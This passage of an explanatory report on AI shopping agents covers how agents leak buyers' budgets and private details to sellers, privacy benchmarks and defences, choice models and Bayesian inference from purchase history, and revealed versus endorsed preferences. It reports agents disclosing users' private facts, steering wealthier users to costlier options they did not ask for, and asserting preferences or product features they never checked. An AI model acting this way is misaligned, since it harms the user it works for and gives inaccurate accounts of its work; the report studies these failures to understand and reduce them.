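The reader may have inferred a low budget just from the words "grad student". To test this, Alavi and Nozari had another AI remove jobs, possessions, hobbies, life stage and remarks about money from the conversations, leaving the product questions and the reactions to prices. The slope barely fell, to 0.93, so the remaining text was still informative. The student's agent had asked whether it was worth going from a $50 pair to a $90 one, while the audiophile's agent had asked about technical specifications and raised no objection to $399.99. Some clues were more obvious, such as an edited opening line that still included a request for options that were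 "good quality and reasonably priced".

In the other check, they removed all words about money from the descriptions themselves and ran new conversations. The slope was 0.85, and the estimate for the student rose from $88 to $142. Without the words "very tight budget", the agent showed more interest in mid-priced headphones. So Ruth can't assume that saying nothing about money will get her a lower price.

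The experiment has large gaps. It covered one product, and all the buyers and sellers were simulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every part, including the reader, and a model may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. Alavi and Nozari argue from theories of how language models role-play that other models would behave the same way, but they didn't test any. They also chose each character's "true" willingness to pay themselves. When they wrote two more characters for the $300 level, the average estimates ranged from $290 for an investment analyst to $480 for an audio engineer. Nobody used the estimates to set a price, so the study doesn't show how sellers would act on what they learn.

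The 0.21 comes from agents that had a confidential limit but knew nothing else about the buyer, so they had no character to play. A real user would give the agent both a limit and a description, as Ruth does. The experiment didn't test that combination, so it gives no reason to think that adding a limit would stop the description from leaking.

A seller who guesses too high can also hurt the buyer. In Xie's mathematical model, the seller's agent estimates that a product is worth m_S to the buyer and promises to leave her a share η of that value, while the buyer's own agent estimates the value at m_B and insists on a share σ. They can trade only if:

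(1 − η) × m_S ≤ (1 − σ) × m_B

Suppose both sides agree that Ruth should keep 20% of what the shoes are worth to her. If the shop's agent thinks they are worth $150 to her, it asks $120. If her own agent thinks they are worth $130, it won't go above $104. The deal falls through even though both agents followed the same rule. The model has no data behind it, but under it Ruth has a reason to want sellers to know something about her, because if she seems richer than she is, she may miss out on shoes she would have been glad to buy.

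### Which disclosures are improper

Ruth's agent has to give the shop her size and somewhere to send the shoes, so she needs a way to decide which facts may go to whom. Privacy researchers often use contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, no fact is private in itself, and a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting it came from. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, give the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but wouldn't expect to reach a bank's loan officer. Similarly, Ruth may properly mention her sore knees to someone fitting her shoes, but that information shouldn't reach a company selling her insurance. She may tell her agent her $140 limit, since its job is to use it for her, but not the shop, which would use it against her.

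Agents are not good at observing such norms. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them on 936 tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. In one, a recruiter wants the agent to update a hiring manager on a candidate, and the files contain a background check that the manager shouldn't see. No task required the protected details. To choose those details, the researchers had a language model judge each disclosure from a strict, a pragmatic and an unconcerned view of privacy, and they included only the ones that all three views agreed should be withheld.

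The best performer, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, leaked something in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google's agent framework, did so in 94.4%. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 84.7% of the personal preferences. They seem to treat card numbers as sensitive and preferences as harmless, which is a problem for a shopping agent because its profile of the user consists largely of preferences.

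Guo and colleagues used office tasks rather than shopping, worded the instructions to tempt the agents into saying too much, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked. Ordinary errands would presumably go wrong less than 32.5% of the time. The choice of tasks may also have affected the comparison between preferences and card details, although it would have to account for a difference of nearly 68 percentage points. The share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points when each agent repeated every task five times, and an agent that reorders coffee every few weeks has many more than five chances to leak.

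It is less clear whether an agent has to leak information to be useful. Sharma and colleagues set up 4,410 pairs of agents, each agent holding the memories of an invented person, and gave them errands such as negotiating with a landlord. Among the seven open-weight models they tested, those that shared more of the facts an errand required also shared more that it didn't. Qwen3 4B Instruct shared 46% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of the improper ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 25% and 0.8%. Leakage was up to three times as high in six-turn conversations as in single exchanges. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the link between capability and leakage is built into current agents.

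Guo and colleagues' results are evidence against this. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 97% of the tasks and leaked least, while Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99% and leaked most. Newer models apparently differ much more in how much they leak than in how well they complete tasks. But none of those tasks required the private details, whereas an agent that haggles has to consult Ruth's limit before every offer, and the seller can learn something about that limit from each one.

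### What the defences cost

Telling the agent to be discreet is easy and helps a little. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) ran 200 negotiations among groups of agents. When they told the agents exactly which facts to keep secret, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of them instead of 35.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7% instead of 56.0%. Both models are now old. A stricter prompt can also make an agent withhold too much. When Liu tried one on Qwen3.5-9B, the model committed fewer breaches but closed a deal in only 26% of episodes, down from 59%. Instructions also work best on something Ruth can name, such as a number, and she can hardly forbid the agent to hesitate.

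Another defence is for the agent to pass on only what the task needs. It could give the shop the user's shoe size, ask for prices and specifications, and compare the products privately. The user would then miss the shop's advice. In the headphone experiment, the student's agent asked whether the cheapest pair would stay comfortable through long study sessions, and the sales assistant admitted that the padding was basic. A specification sheet might not have included this useful detail. But in pressing the point, the agent also revealed that it was reluctant to spend another $40.

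Ruth can also hold facts back from the agent itself, which may use them to recommend more expensive options even if sellers learn nothing about her. Priyanshu and colleagues had 13 models recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes to 32 invented users who made identical requests. Eight of the models recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. When one user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago, an agent with no information about the user suggested a $91 ticket, while one that had found three emails about finance suggested business class at $601.

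A more expensive flight may be better, and some wealthy travellers would want it, but not those who ask for the cheapest. When the researchers blocked access to financial data, gaps in flight prices shrank from between $92 and $198 to $17 or less. Blocking other facts didn't have that effect. When they hid employment details, GPT-5.5's gap on insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month, as it relied more on the remaining financial clues. Keeping bank statements and salary emails from a shopping agent therefore has little downside. The agent loses a rough guide to what Ruth can afford, but her stated limit is a better guide.

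Alavi and Nozari think the leak they found calls for changes to how delegation works, because editing identity out of the finished conversations achieved so little. They propose three changes but tested none of them. The first is an intermediary that turns the buyer's profile into a generic request before it reaches the agent that talks to the seller. This would worsen the match, because a request for "women's running shoes, size 39" gives a shop no reason to suggest the pair that is easier on the knees. Ruth would also have to trust the intermediary, which would know everything it hid from the shop.

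The second proposal is to rotate profiles, so that the agent appears to be a different kind of shopper each time. This would make it harder for a shop to learn about Ruth, though an account login or a delivery address could undo it. The agent can change her apparent job without harm, but if it poses as a marathon runner one month and a beginner the next, it will get advice meant for somebody else. The third proposal is to pool many buyers' requests so that no seller can link a conversation to a person. The shop could then not use what it knew about Ruth from earlier orders, including the pair she sent back for being too narrow.

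Training may avoid much of this trade-off. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, trained three small models against an AI opponent that read each reply and tried to reconstruct the client's private facts. The reward for a reply was:

R = U − 0.5 × L

U is how far the reply advanced the client's task, and L is the share of private facts that the opponent could recover, weighted by how damaging they were. With this training, Llama 3.1 8B's leakage (L) fell from 37% to 6%, and its usefulness (U) rose from 58% to 63%. The other two models also improved on both measures. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11% and GPT-5.5 leaked 19%. Asking the models to think about loyalty before they replied roughly halved Llama's leakage, did nothing for another small model and made Claude Opus 4.8 slightly worse.

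The trained models don't appear to have protected their clients by lying. Huang and colleagues checked samples of replies and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, about the same as before training. Whether the training led to worse product matches is unknown, because a reply could score well for usefulness without anyone checking that the client ended up with the right product. They also scored leakage one reply at a time, and role coherence might show only over a whole conversation. In any case, Ruth can't train her own agent, so she depends on its maker, which may also be selling to her.

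### What to tell the agent and keep from the shop

Until agents are more discreet, Ruth does best to tell her agent a lot, give it no access to her finances, and have it ask shops for facts instead of explaining her situation to them. The table shows how this applies to her shoes.

| What Ruth tells her agent | What the agent tells or asks the shop |
|---|---|
| She won't go over $140, or $200 a month in total | Asks the full price with delivery, and silently drops pairs that cost too much |
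| Her knees hurt after half an hour | Asks which pairs have the most cushioning |
| Her old pair has worn through and she has nothing to run in | Asks for delivery dates without saying why |
| She likes her current brand because it makes wide shoes | Asks for wide shoes from any brand |
| Her size, and the glue she is allergic to | Passes these on, since the shop can't help without them |

An agent should keep the user's urgency and enthusiasm private, along with the limit. The program in Liu's benchmark conceded less to agents that revealed a deadline, a lack of alternatives or eagerness for a deal. Rowan's cowboy would have revealed eagerness.

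This matters most where a seller can vary the offer, by haggling or by choosing who gets a discount. Ruth's coffee order carries less risk because her agent buys the same bag at a listed price and doesn't negotiate. But a shop that receives the order every month, whatever the price, can tell that nobody is comparing alternatives.

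## How the agent infers preferences from purchase history

Ruth has asked her agent to keep her supplied with coffee, but she has never told it whether she would accept a cheaper brand. The agent has to infer that from her past purchases.

The agent may have five kinds of records to work from. Orders show what the user bought, when, at what price and where it was shipped. Returns show what she sent back and sometimes why. Reviews, if she writes any, give her reasons in her own words. Searches can reveal a need even when she buys nothing, since someone who searches for "wide running shoes" probably has wide feet. Past conversations contain the preferences she has stated, mixed in with everything else she has talked about.

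Orders make up a small part of the records an agent can learn from. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from the logs of a video platform where people also shop. Over a period of up to 60 days, the average user left 187 records, of which 105 concerned videos or livestreams and only 18 were orders. The researchers ranked orders as the most important records, followed by items placed in the cart, likes and views, and they discarded views shorter than ten seconds. That ranking seems right for most purchases, since paying for something takes more commitment than looking at it. But it gives a birthday present Ruth buys for someone else the same rank as the breakfast she buys for herself.

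An agent can infer preferences from these records in two main ways. It can fit a choice model, which represents Ruth's tastes as numerical weights, or have a language model read the records and describe her in sentences.

### Tastes as weights

A standard choice model is the logit, which goes back to McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). It starts from an item's utility, meaning how much the item is worth to the shopper overall, and splits it into two parts:

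U = V + ε

V is the part that the item's recorded features explain, and ε is everything else. In the simplest version, V is a weighted sum of the features. For coffee, with brand and price as the only features, it could be:

V = β × (brand A) − γ × (price)

"Brand A" equals 1 for a bag of that brand and 0 for any other, so β measures how much Ruth values the brand. γ measures how much each extra dollar puts her off. The model assumes that she picks the bag with the highest U. The agent can't see ε, so it can only work out how probable each choice is. If ε varies independently from item to item and follows the same distribution for all of them (a bell-like curve called the Gumbel), the probability that she picks item i takes the form given in *The Multinomial Logit Model*:

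P(i) = exp(V_i) ÷ [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_J)]

Allouah and colleagues fitted this formula to AI agents in their mock shop, and here it is applied to the shopper herself. The exponential function, exp, makes every item's score positive, and dividing by the total for all J items in the choice set makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose brand A costs $9 and its rival costs $6. A shopper with β = 2.5 and γ = 0.1 cares a lot about the brand and little about the price. Her V is 1.6 for brand A and −0.6 for the rival, which gives her a 90% chance of choosing brand A. A shopper with β = 0 and γ = 0.46 cares only about price and chooses brand A about 20% of the time.

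*Logit Model*, a set of econometrics course slides, treats ε as the value of features that the analyst doesn't observe, while Reusens and colleagues also allow for noise and bias in the decision itself. The formula is the same either way, but the agent should react differently. If Ruth once bought the rival because it had been roasted more recently, the agent could start checking roast dates, but it has nothing to learn from a purchase she made by clicking on the wrong bag.

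The agent fits the model by finding the weights that make Ruth's purchases most probable. A handful of orders isn't enough to determine these weights. If she has chosen brand A every time, for example, the fit keeps improving however large β gets. The usual remedy is to estimate how the weights vary across many shoppers, start Ruth's weights near the average, and adjust them as her orders come in.

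Prices also have to vary. A shopper with β = 5.2 and γ = 1 has the same 90% chance of paying $9 for brand A over a $6 rival as the brand-lover above. Dividing β by γ gives the premium at which a shopper is equally likely to choose either bag, which is $25 for the brand-lover but only $5.20 for this shopper. If brand A went up to $12 and the rival stayed at $6, the brand-lover would still choose brand A 87% of the time, while this shopper would choose it only 31% of the time. If Ruth's orders were all made at $9 and $6, the agent couldn't tell which of the two shoppers she resembles, however many orders it had.

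Brand and price aren't enough to infer a user's preferences for most products. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a product that someone had bought and another that the same person had looked at, and asked it which was the purchase. It was right 58% of the time when it saw only price, promotions and delivery terms, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 82% of the time when it saw everything except those, such as materials and ingredients.

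### Four bags of coffee

Suppose the agent begins with two descriptions of Ruth, "loyal to brand A" and "buys on price", and considers them equally likely. They correspond to the first two sets of weights above, so they give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 that she chooses brand A at $9 over the $6 rival. She then does so four times. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

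P(loyal) = 0.9⁴ ÷ (0.9⁴ + 0.2⁴) ≈ 99.8%

Each purchase multiplies the odds in favour of loyalty by 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5. Four purchases multiply them by about 410.

Suppose the rival was out of stock on three of the four occasions. If Ruth needed coffee, she would have bought brand A under either description, because there was nothing else to buy. Those three purchases therefore leave the odds unchanged. Only the remaining purchase is informative, so the probability of loyalty is about 82%.

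| Purchases of brand A so far | Rival always in stock | Rival in stock only the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 95% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 82% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 82% |

The order history is identical in both columns. An agent that sees only the orders can still avoid the error by accounting for not knowing whether the rival was available. If it assumes a 50% chance that the rival was missing at each purchase, it will be about 86% confident in the preference after four purchases.

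The difference between 82% and 99.8% matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ruth's fifth order is for the rival, at the same prices. That order had a probability of 0.1 under the loyal description and 0.8 under the price description, so the odds of loyalty fall to an eighth of what they were. The agent that started at 99.8% still puts the probability that she is loyal at 98%, while the one that started at 82% drops to 36% and now rates the price description as more likely.

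Both figures also assume that one of the two descriptions is true. If we add a third, "presses the reorder button without looking", which predicts brand A every time, and give all three equal odds at the start, then after four purchases with the rival in stock, the probability of the reorder description is 60% and that of loyalty is 40%. Someone who reorders from habit might be happy to save $3, so the agent should ask before ruling that out.

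### Orders that mean something else

The choice set depends on what Ruth saw as well as what was in stock. If she saw brand A at the top of the page and never scrolled down to its rival, her order doesn't show that she rejected the rival. The agent would need a log of what the page displayed at the time, with prices and availability. The shop may have one, but an agent that reads only her order confirmations doesn't. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their benchmark, where what people bought depended partly on ranking, stock and the platform.

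A complete list of the options can mislead the agent too. Under the logit, the odds of choosing one item over another never depend on what else is for sale, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model without it. Suppose the shop lists the same rival coffee three times, under three sellers. The logit treats these listings as three separate alternatives that Ruth rejected, so one purchase of brand A puts the probability that she is loyal at 91% instead of 82%. The agent therefore also needs to know which listings are the same product.

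A gift order reflects what Ruth thinks someone else would like. A bag of brand A bought for a friend is no evidence of her own loyalty, so the agent should leave the odds unchanged. The agent can recognize some gifts by a different delivery address or a gift message, but if Ruth wraps the present at home, the order has neither. The agent would then have to ask her, or notice that she went on to order her own coffee on the usual day.

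When people share an account, the agent can infer preferences that none of them has. Suppose Ruth is loyal to brand A, her flatmate is just as loyal to the rival, and each orders two bags on the same account. The calculation above puts loyalty to brand A at 24% and buying on price at 76%, although neither of them cares about the price. Separate logins would prevent this. Without them, the agent could look for differences in the device, payment card or time of day, but these are only clues, since flatmates sometimes borrow each other's laptops.

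One-off needs are hard to recognise at the time. If Ruth buys instant coffee for a camping trip, the agent may conclude that her tastes have changed. Other purchases that week, such as gas canisters, might explain the coffee, and so would a note about the trip in her calendar. Without such clues, the agent has to wait until the jar would have run out and see whether she buys another. How long to wait depends on the product, because a year without an order is much stronger evidence that she has stopped buying coffee than that she has stopped buying running shoes.

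A purchase made during a promotion is weaker evidence of brand loyalty. If the shop cuts brand A to $6, the same price as the rival, the loyal shopper chooses it 92% of the time and the price shopper chooses it half the time. One purchase then raises the probability of loyalty to 65%, compared with 82% at full price. The agent can correct for this if it knows the usual price, the promotional price and the rival's price that day. It also needs to know quantities. If a shopper buys five bags in a sale and then none for two months, the agent may mistake this for a new coffee habit that soon ended.

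Keeping an item suggests satisfaction only if returning it would have been easy. Suppose Ruth keeps 98% of the running shoes she likes. She also keeps 30% of those she dislikes when returns are free and simple, and 80% when they involve a queue at the post office. If the agent starts at even odds that she likes a pair, her keeping it raises the chance to 77% when returns are easy but only 55% when they involve a queue. The shop's return terms and Ruth's return history would help the agent interpret a kept pair, which is weak evidence if she has never returned anything. Briefly asking her whether she likes the shoes after she has run in them for a few weeks would help more.

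Even if the agent has all of this context, Ruth may regret a purchase. Once the agent places the coffee orders itself, they are no longer her choices.

### A profile in sentences

Language models can handle records that don't fit easily into a formula, such as a complaint in a review. *PAARS* (Mansour, Perelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Amazon used a language model to turn shopping histories into written personas. They gave the model six months of a customer's searches, views and purchases, plus any older purchases, and sent it two prompts in succession.

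In response to the first prompt, the model writes a consumer profile covering gender, age, relationships, education, industry, salary range, home ownership, parental status and interests. It must give a reason for each entry. The second prompt contains this profile and the purchase history, and the model describes how the customer approaches products, price, value, selection, reviews, brand reputation and quality. The persona combines both answers, the model's reasoning and the purchase history.

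In an illustrative example, a customer searches for waterproof hiking shoes, buys a pair of boots, and two days later buys a paperback guide to solo travel. The resulting persona is a single person aged 30 to 45 who will invest in durable outdoor gear and prefers paperbacks to hardcovers. The age is inferred from an interest in "solo travel and gear", and the relationship status from buying solo travel books. The inference about outdoor gear is reasonable, but the one about relationship status is poor, since married people also travel alone and buy books for friends who do.

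The prompt encourages guesses like that one by instructing the model to fill in every field and make its best guess when it isn't certain. The second prompt then presents the guesses as facts about the customer, so a wrong salary range can turn into a wrong statement about price sensitivity. Recording the reasons is a safeguard, though, because a person who reads "single, because of solo travel books" can see how weak the evidence is.

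A model might describe Ruth as "loyal to brand A, not sensitive to price". That description omits how many purchases it is based on and whether the rival brand was in stock. Unlike a fitted β, a sentence can easily include these details, as in "bought brand A four times, but three times there was no alternative". But the model can write that sentence only if somebody recorded what was in stock at the time.

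Mansour and colleagues tested the personas in 4,600 cases by asking Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, which of four items a customer had bought. The other three items came from a pool of random items, and the researchers removed all four from the history beforehand.

| What the model knew about the customer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| Consumer profile only | 36% |
| Shopping preferences only | 39% |
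| Raw history only | 41% |
| Full persona, including the history | 47% |

Neither summary did as well as the raw history, so each evidently loses some useful information. Adding the summaries to the history improved performance by six percentage points, perhaps because they pointed the model to patterns it would otherwise have missed. An agent should probably keep the original records as well as the profile it writes from them.

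The personas had a different purpose from Ruth's agent. Mansour and colleagues wanted to simulate crowds of shoppers, for example to predict how a change in search results would affect sales. They point out that a crowd can behave realistically even if its members don't match real individuals. Some of the errors about individuals cancel out in a crowd, but they don't when an agent shops for one person.

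The profile also depends on what the model sees when writing it. *P3Rec* (Chen, Lu and Cheng, 2026) distinguishes between a summary written from past purchases alone and one written after the model learns what the person bought next. The first captures stable tastes but gives little help with any particular decision. The second identifies the tastes that explain one purchase, but the model may select evidence to fit the purchase it already knows about. *P3Rec* combines the two to train a recommendation system. The second kind is risky as a written profile. If Ruth buys red shoes and the model has to explain why, it will probably cite something red in her history, whether or not colour mattered to her.

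### Finding the right part of the profile

A long purchase history may not fit into a single prompt, and most of it is irrelevant to the current purchase. The agent therefore stores the records and retrieves a few for each request.

In *Shopping Companion*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave their agents two tools for looking through a user's old conversations. Before any request arrives, a program splits the conversations into single turns and converts each turn into a list of 384 numbers, so that turns with similar meanings get similar numbers. When Ruth asks for running shoes, the agent writes a search, such as "problems with running shoes". The first tool converts the search in the same way and returns the turns with the closest numbers. The second tool opens the whole conversation that a turn came from.

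The second step matters because a fragment can be misleading. "Lots of cushioning, please" might come from a conversation about a sofa. The first step can also miss relevant details, since a search for "shoe size and brand" may not find a remark about sore knees.

Yang and colleagues used a simpler method to select records. They took up to 60 from the same product category as the request, prioritizing orders and long views, and filled any remaining places with recent records from other categories. Both models tested were slightly less accurate with 240 records than with 60.

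### Guessing a purchase from behaviour

APeB tests whether an agent can use such a history to identify the product a shopper bought. Each of its 5,648 cases is a real purchase from the video platform, made within 30 minutes of the shopper's first search. To select purchases that took some deliberation, Yang and colleagues required the shopper to have searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and viewed at least nine other products in the same category as the one they bought. The agent receives the history, a search and the products the shopper viewed, about 14 on average, and ranks its top five. Its answer counts as correct if the purchased product comes first.

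The two versions of the search are the shopper's first relevant attempt, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the last specific search before the purchase, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table compares GPT-5.2 with UniSAR, a conventional recommendation model that the researchers trained on past searches and purchases.

| Search | Alternatives | History | GPT-5.2 | UniSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
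| Vague | Viewed by the shopper | No | 23.8% | 14.1% |
| Vague | Viewed by the shopper | Yes | 25.6% | 25.9% |
| Specific | Viewed by the shopper | No | 33.4% | 18.3% |
| Specific | Viewed by the shopper | Yes | 37.4% | 29.2% |
| Vague | Random products | Yes | 95.9% | 81.3% |

The task is almost trivial when the alternatives are random products, because a model can rule out a blender without knowing anything about the shopper. When the alternatives were products the shopper had considered, GPT-5.2 was right about a quarter of the time, and the other language models were close behind. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, scored 25.4%. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.2 also ranked the purchased product in its top five in 78% of cases, which is useful for an agent that recommends a short list but much less useful for one that has to choose what to buy.

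Adding the shopper's history raised GPT-5.2's score on vague searches by less than two points but nearly doubled UniSAR's. The history evidently contains useful information that language models mostly fail to use. In another test that supports this, GPT-5.2 had to pick which of two products the shopper bought. It was right 71% of the time with no history, 68% with a stranger's history, and 83% with the shopper's own.

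However, nobody should expect an agent to score 100%. Yang and colleagues gave people 100 of the cases, and they ranked the purchased product first 34% of the time on vague searches and 40% on specific ones. GPT-5.2 scored 25% and 38% on the same cases. People did clearly better only on vague searches, though 100 cases is a small sample. They still missed most purchases, perhaps because many depended on things the history doesn't record. APeB, like CoShop, also counts only one product as correct.

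To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers had three of the tested models grade the intermediate steps, focusing on agents that could search the purchase history themselves. On vague requests, the records these agents retrieved scored 81 out of 100 for matching the agent's own search, but only 49 for helping to identify the purchase. The search tool mostly returned what the agents asked for, but they were searching for the wrong things. Only 14% went on to a second round of searching.

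Better retrieval wouldn't fix everything. In another test, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract a list of preferences from the history, without seeing the products, and gave models the list instead of the raw records. Two weaker models gained between one and two points, while GPT-5.2 stayed at about 25%. The test can't show whether the list left out the preferences that mattered or the model couldn't use them to separate similar products.

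When a model first used the history to make a vague search more specific, the average score across eight models rose by only 1.7 points. GPT-5.2's score rose by nearly 12 points when shoppers wrote their own specific searches. Ruth will probably help her agent more by typing "cushioned road shoes, wide fit" instead of "running shoes" than by giving it another month of records.

### Remembering what the user said

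Shopping Companion makes it easier to tell whether an agent failed to find the right memory or failed to use it. Its simulated users have already stated their preferences, so the agent doesn't need to infer them from purchases. Yu and colleagues generated conversations in which a user explains what they want from a product and what doesn't matter to them, and hid these conversations among dozens of unrelated chats on topics such as Italian recipes or birthday plans. A user's full history runs to about 106,000 tokens, the length of a novel.

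The request includes none of the preferences. In half of the tasks, the agent must find one product among about 1.3 million from the online retailer Lazada. In the other half, it must choose several products that fit a voucher and a budget. Any product that meets the request and the stated preferences counts as correct, which makes the scores look much better than APeB's. Another language model grades the results, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

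GPT-5 succeeded in 64.5% of the 200 test tasks, with 75% on single products and 54% on bundles. When the researchers gave it the relevant conversations, it succeeded in 79%. On this evidence, about two fifths of its failures came from failing to find or recognise the relevant memories. The rest happened even when it was given those memories.

In a breakdown of 69 failed attempts, memory accounts for a smaller share, about a fifth. In seven of them the agent claimed preferences that it hadn't checked against the full conversation, and in another seven it skipped necessary steps, such as opening the conversation. But the breakdown assigns each failure a single cause, and an attempt can go wrong in two ways at once. Giving the agent the right memories is a more direct test, so two fifths is probably more accurate.

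The most common error, in 27 of the 69 attempts, was to recommend a product without confirming that it had the features the user wanted. The agent would read a title, assume, for example, that the product was safe for pets, and not open the page where it could have checked. Ruth's agent could remember her knees and still buy a shoe because its name included the word "comfort". Other errors, such as combining products from different shops when the voucher covered only one, had nothing to do with preferences.

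GPT-5's success rate rose from 64.5% to 70% when the agent listed the preferences it had inferred and a simulated user could tell it which were wrong or missing, without giving the right answers. Without feedback, the rate fell from 64.5% to 52.5% when the agent had to infer preferences and shop in a single stage instead of listing the preferences first. It therefore seems worthwhile to have an agent write down the preferences it infers before shopping, even if nobody reads the list.

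Training helped much more. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on successful examples and then by trial and error. In the final version, the model earned a reward each time a search returned the right conversation or a suitable product. Its success rate rose from 25% to 63.5% of tasks, almost level with GPT-5. The training and test tasks came from the same generator, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

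Real users are also less consistent than these. Yu and colleagues removed or rewrote any preference that conflicted with something else in a user's history, so that every task had a clear answer. Ruth asks for fewer crisps but buys a packet every Friday, and her agent has to deal with that conflict.

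## When past purchases are not what the user would endorse

Ruth's Friday crisps are the easiest purchase for her agent to predict. Suppose she has bought a packet on 50 of the last 52 Fridays. She bought them for herself, at full price, with plenty of other snacks to choose from, so missing context hasn't misled the agent. If it predicts that she will buy another packet this Friday, it will probably be right. But that doesn't settle whether it should order one, because Ruth has said she wants to eat fewer.

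More purchase records would help an agent predict what the user will buy, but wouldn't show whether the user would endorse buying it. Yang and colleagues tested whether models could identify a shopper's purchase, and counted whatever the shopper had paid for as the correct answer. An agent with a perfect score on such a test would order the crisps every week, even if the user wanted to stop buying them.

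Ruth's words don't settle the matter either. "Fewer" doesn't rule out any particular packet, since every Friday she could sincerely say that she'll eat this one and skip the next.

### Wanting crisps and wanting to want them

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the classic account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their own desires. Ruth wants crisps, but she may also want not to act on that craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

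Frankfurt compared drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and struggles against it, while another is glad to have it. Both take the drug, so their behaviour doesn't show which is which. He also described a "wanton", someone who doesn't care which of their desires they act on. Ruth's receipts would be the same whichever of these people she was like.

An endorsed preference is close to what Frankfurt had in mind, but it must also survive learning the relevant facts. If Ruth wants to cut down only because she thinks a packet contains twice as much salt as it does, she might drop the wish after reading the label. What she endorses can also differ from what is good for her. A doctor might prefer that she ate no crisps, but if Ruth has thought about it and wants her Friday packet, she endorses it.

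A desire about a desire isn't necessarily wiser than the desire it's about. Ruth could have picked hers up from an advert for a gym. She could also have doubts about it, then doubts about those doubts, and so on. Frankfurt thought a person could end this regress by identifying decisively with one desire. But an agent can't observe Ruth doing that, so it has to rely on what she tells it.

### Revealed and normative preferences

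Economists make a similar distinction. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain what someone does, and normative preferences as those that represent the person's actual interests. The two are often the same. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla probably does prefer chocolate. The paper lists five circumstances in which they are more likely to differ, and Ruth's shopping can involve all of them.

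| Circumstance | Evidence or example in the paper | In Ruth's shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a default | At four companies, 25–43% of new staff joined a savings plan when they had to opt in, and 86–96% when they had to opt out | Coffee that arrives unless she cancels it |
| Complexity | Ten more funds on a plan's menu went with 1.5 to 2 percentage points less participation | Shoes with dozens of features |
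| Little experience | New credit card holders paid about four times the fees of experienced ones | Her first trail shoes |
| Marketing | People buy Coke even though they prefer Pepsi in blind tastings | A coffee brand she knows from adverts |
| Costs and benefits at different times | People plan to save more and then don't | Crisps |

The last row has a simple mathematical explanation, called present bias. A present-biased person gives full weight to whatever happens now and multiplies everything later by β, a number below 1. Beshears and colleagues use β = ½ and an investment that costs 4 now and pays back 6 afterwards. Crisps are the mirror image. Suppose a packet gives Ruth 4 units of pleasure while she eats it and costs her 6 units later, in regret or health. How she values Friday's packet then depends on when she decides:

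On Monday: ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1

On Friday, with the packet in front of her: 4 − ½ × 6 = +1

On Monday she would turn down the crisps, but on Friday she takes them, even though she has learned nothing new and applies the same rule on both days. The formula doesn't show which day's choice the agent should follow. Beshears and colleagues say that revealed preferences can't be a reliable guide in such a case, and that we need further assumptions about what matters.

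Beshears and colleagues suggest six ways to identify normative preferences, though they consider none ideal. These include giving more weight to the choices of experienced people, making people choose without a default, and listening to what people say they want. Economists have traditionally distrusted what people say they want because people don't have to act on it. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. Beshears and colleagues still think such statements should carry some weight, partly because a researcher can ask people about a choice at any time, such as four hours before they reach a restaurant.

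For the crisps, these methods disagree. Ruth has eaten hundreds of packets and knows what she is getting, so she should have her crisps if experienced choices count for more, but fewer of them if her statements count. Beshears and colleagues suggest that governments should offer advice only where the measures agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. An agent that copied this rule would say nothing about crisps, which would be odd because Ruth brought the subject up.

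### When eating more means enjoying it less

Ruth may buy more of something without liking it more, so a shopping agent can misjudge her preferences if it makes the reasonable assumption that the two go together. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can fail on social media, even when a company wants only to make its users happy. Its opening example is a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves the chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

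In their model, two systems share control of a person. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to start, and whether to go on, whenever system 1 leaves it the choice. The model can describe Ruth and an open packet with four quantities:

- **v** is what a handful is worth to system 2 while she still wants one.
- **W** is what she gives up by eating a handful, whether she wants it or not.
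- **q** is the chance, after each handful, that she still wants another.
- **p** is the chance, after each handful, that system 1 makes her take another regardless.

She wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) handfuls on average, and once she has had enough, system 1 adds another p ÷ (1 − p). Her expected net benefit is therefore:

(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

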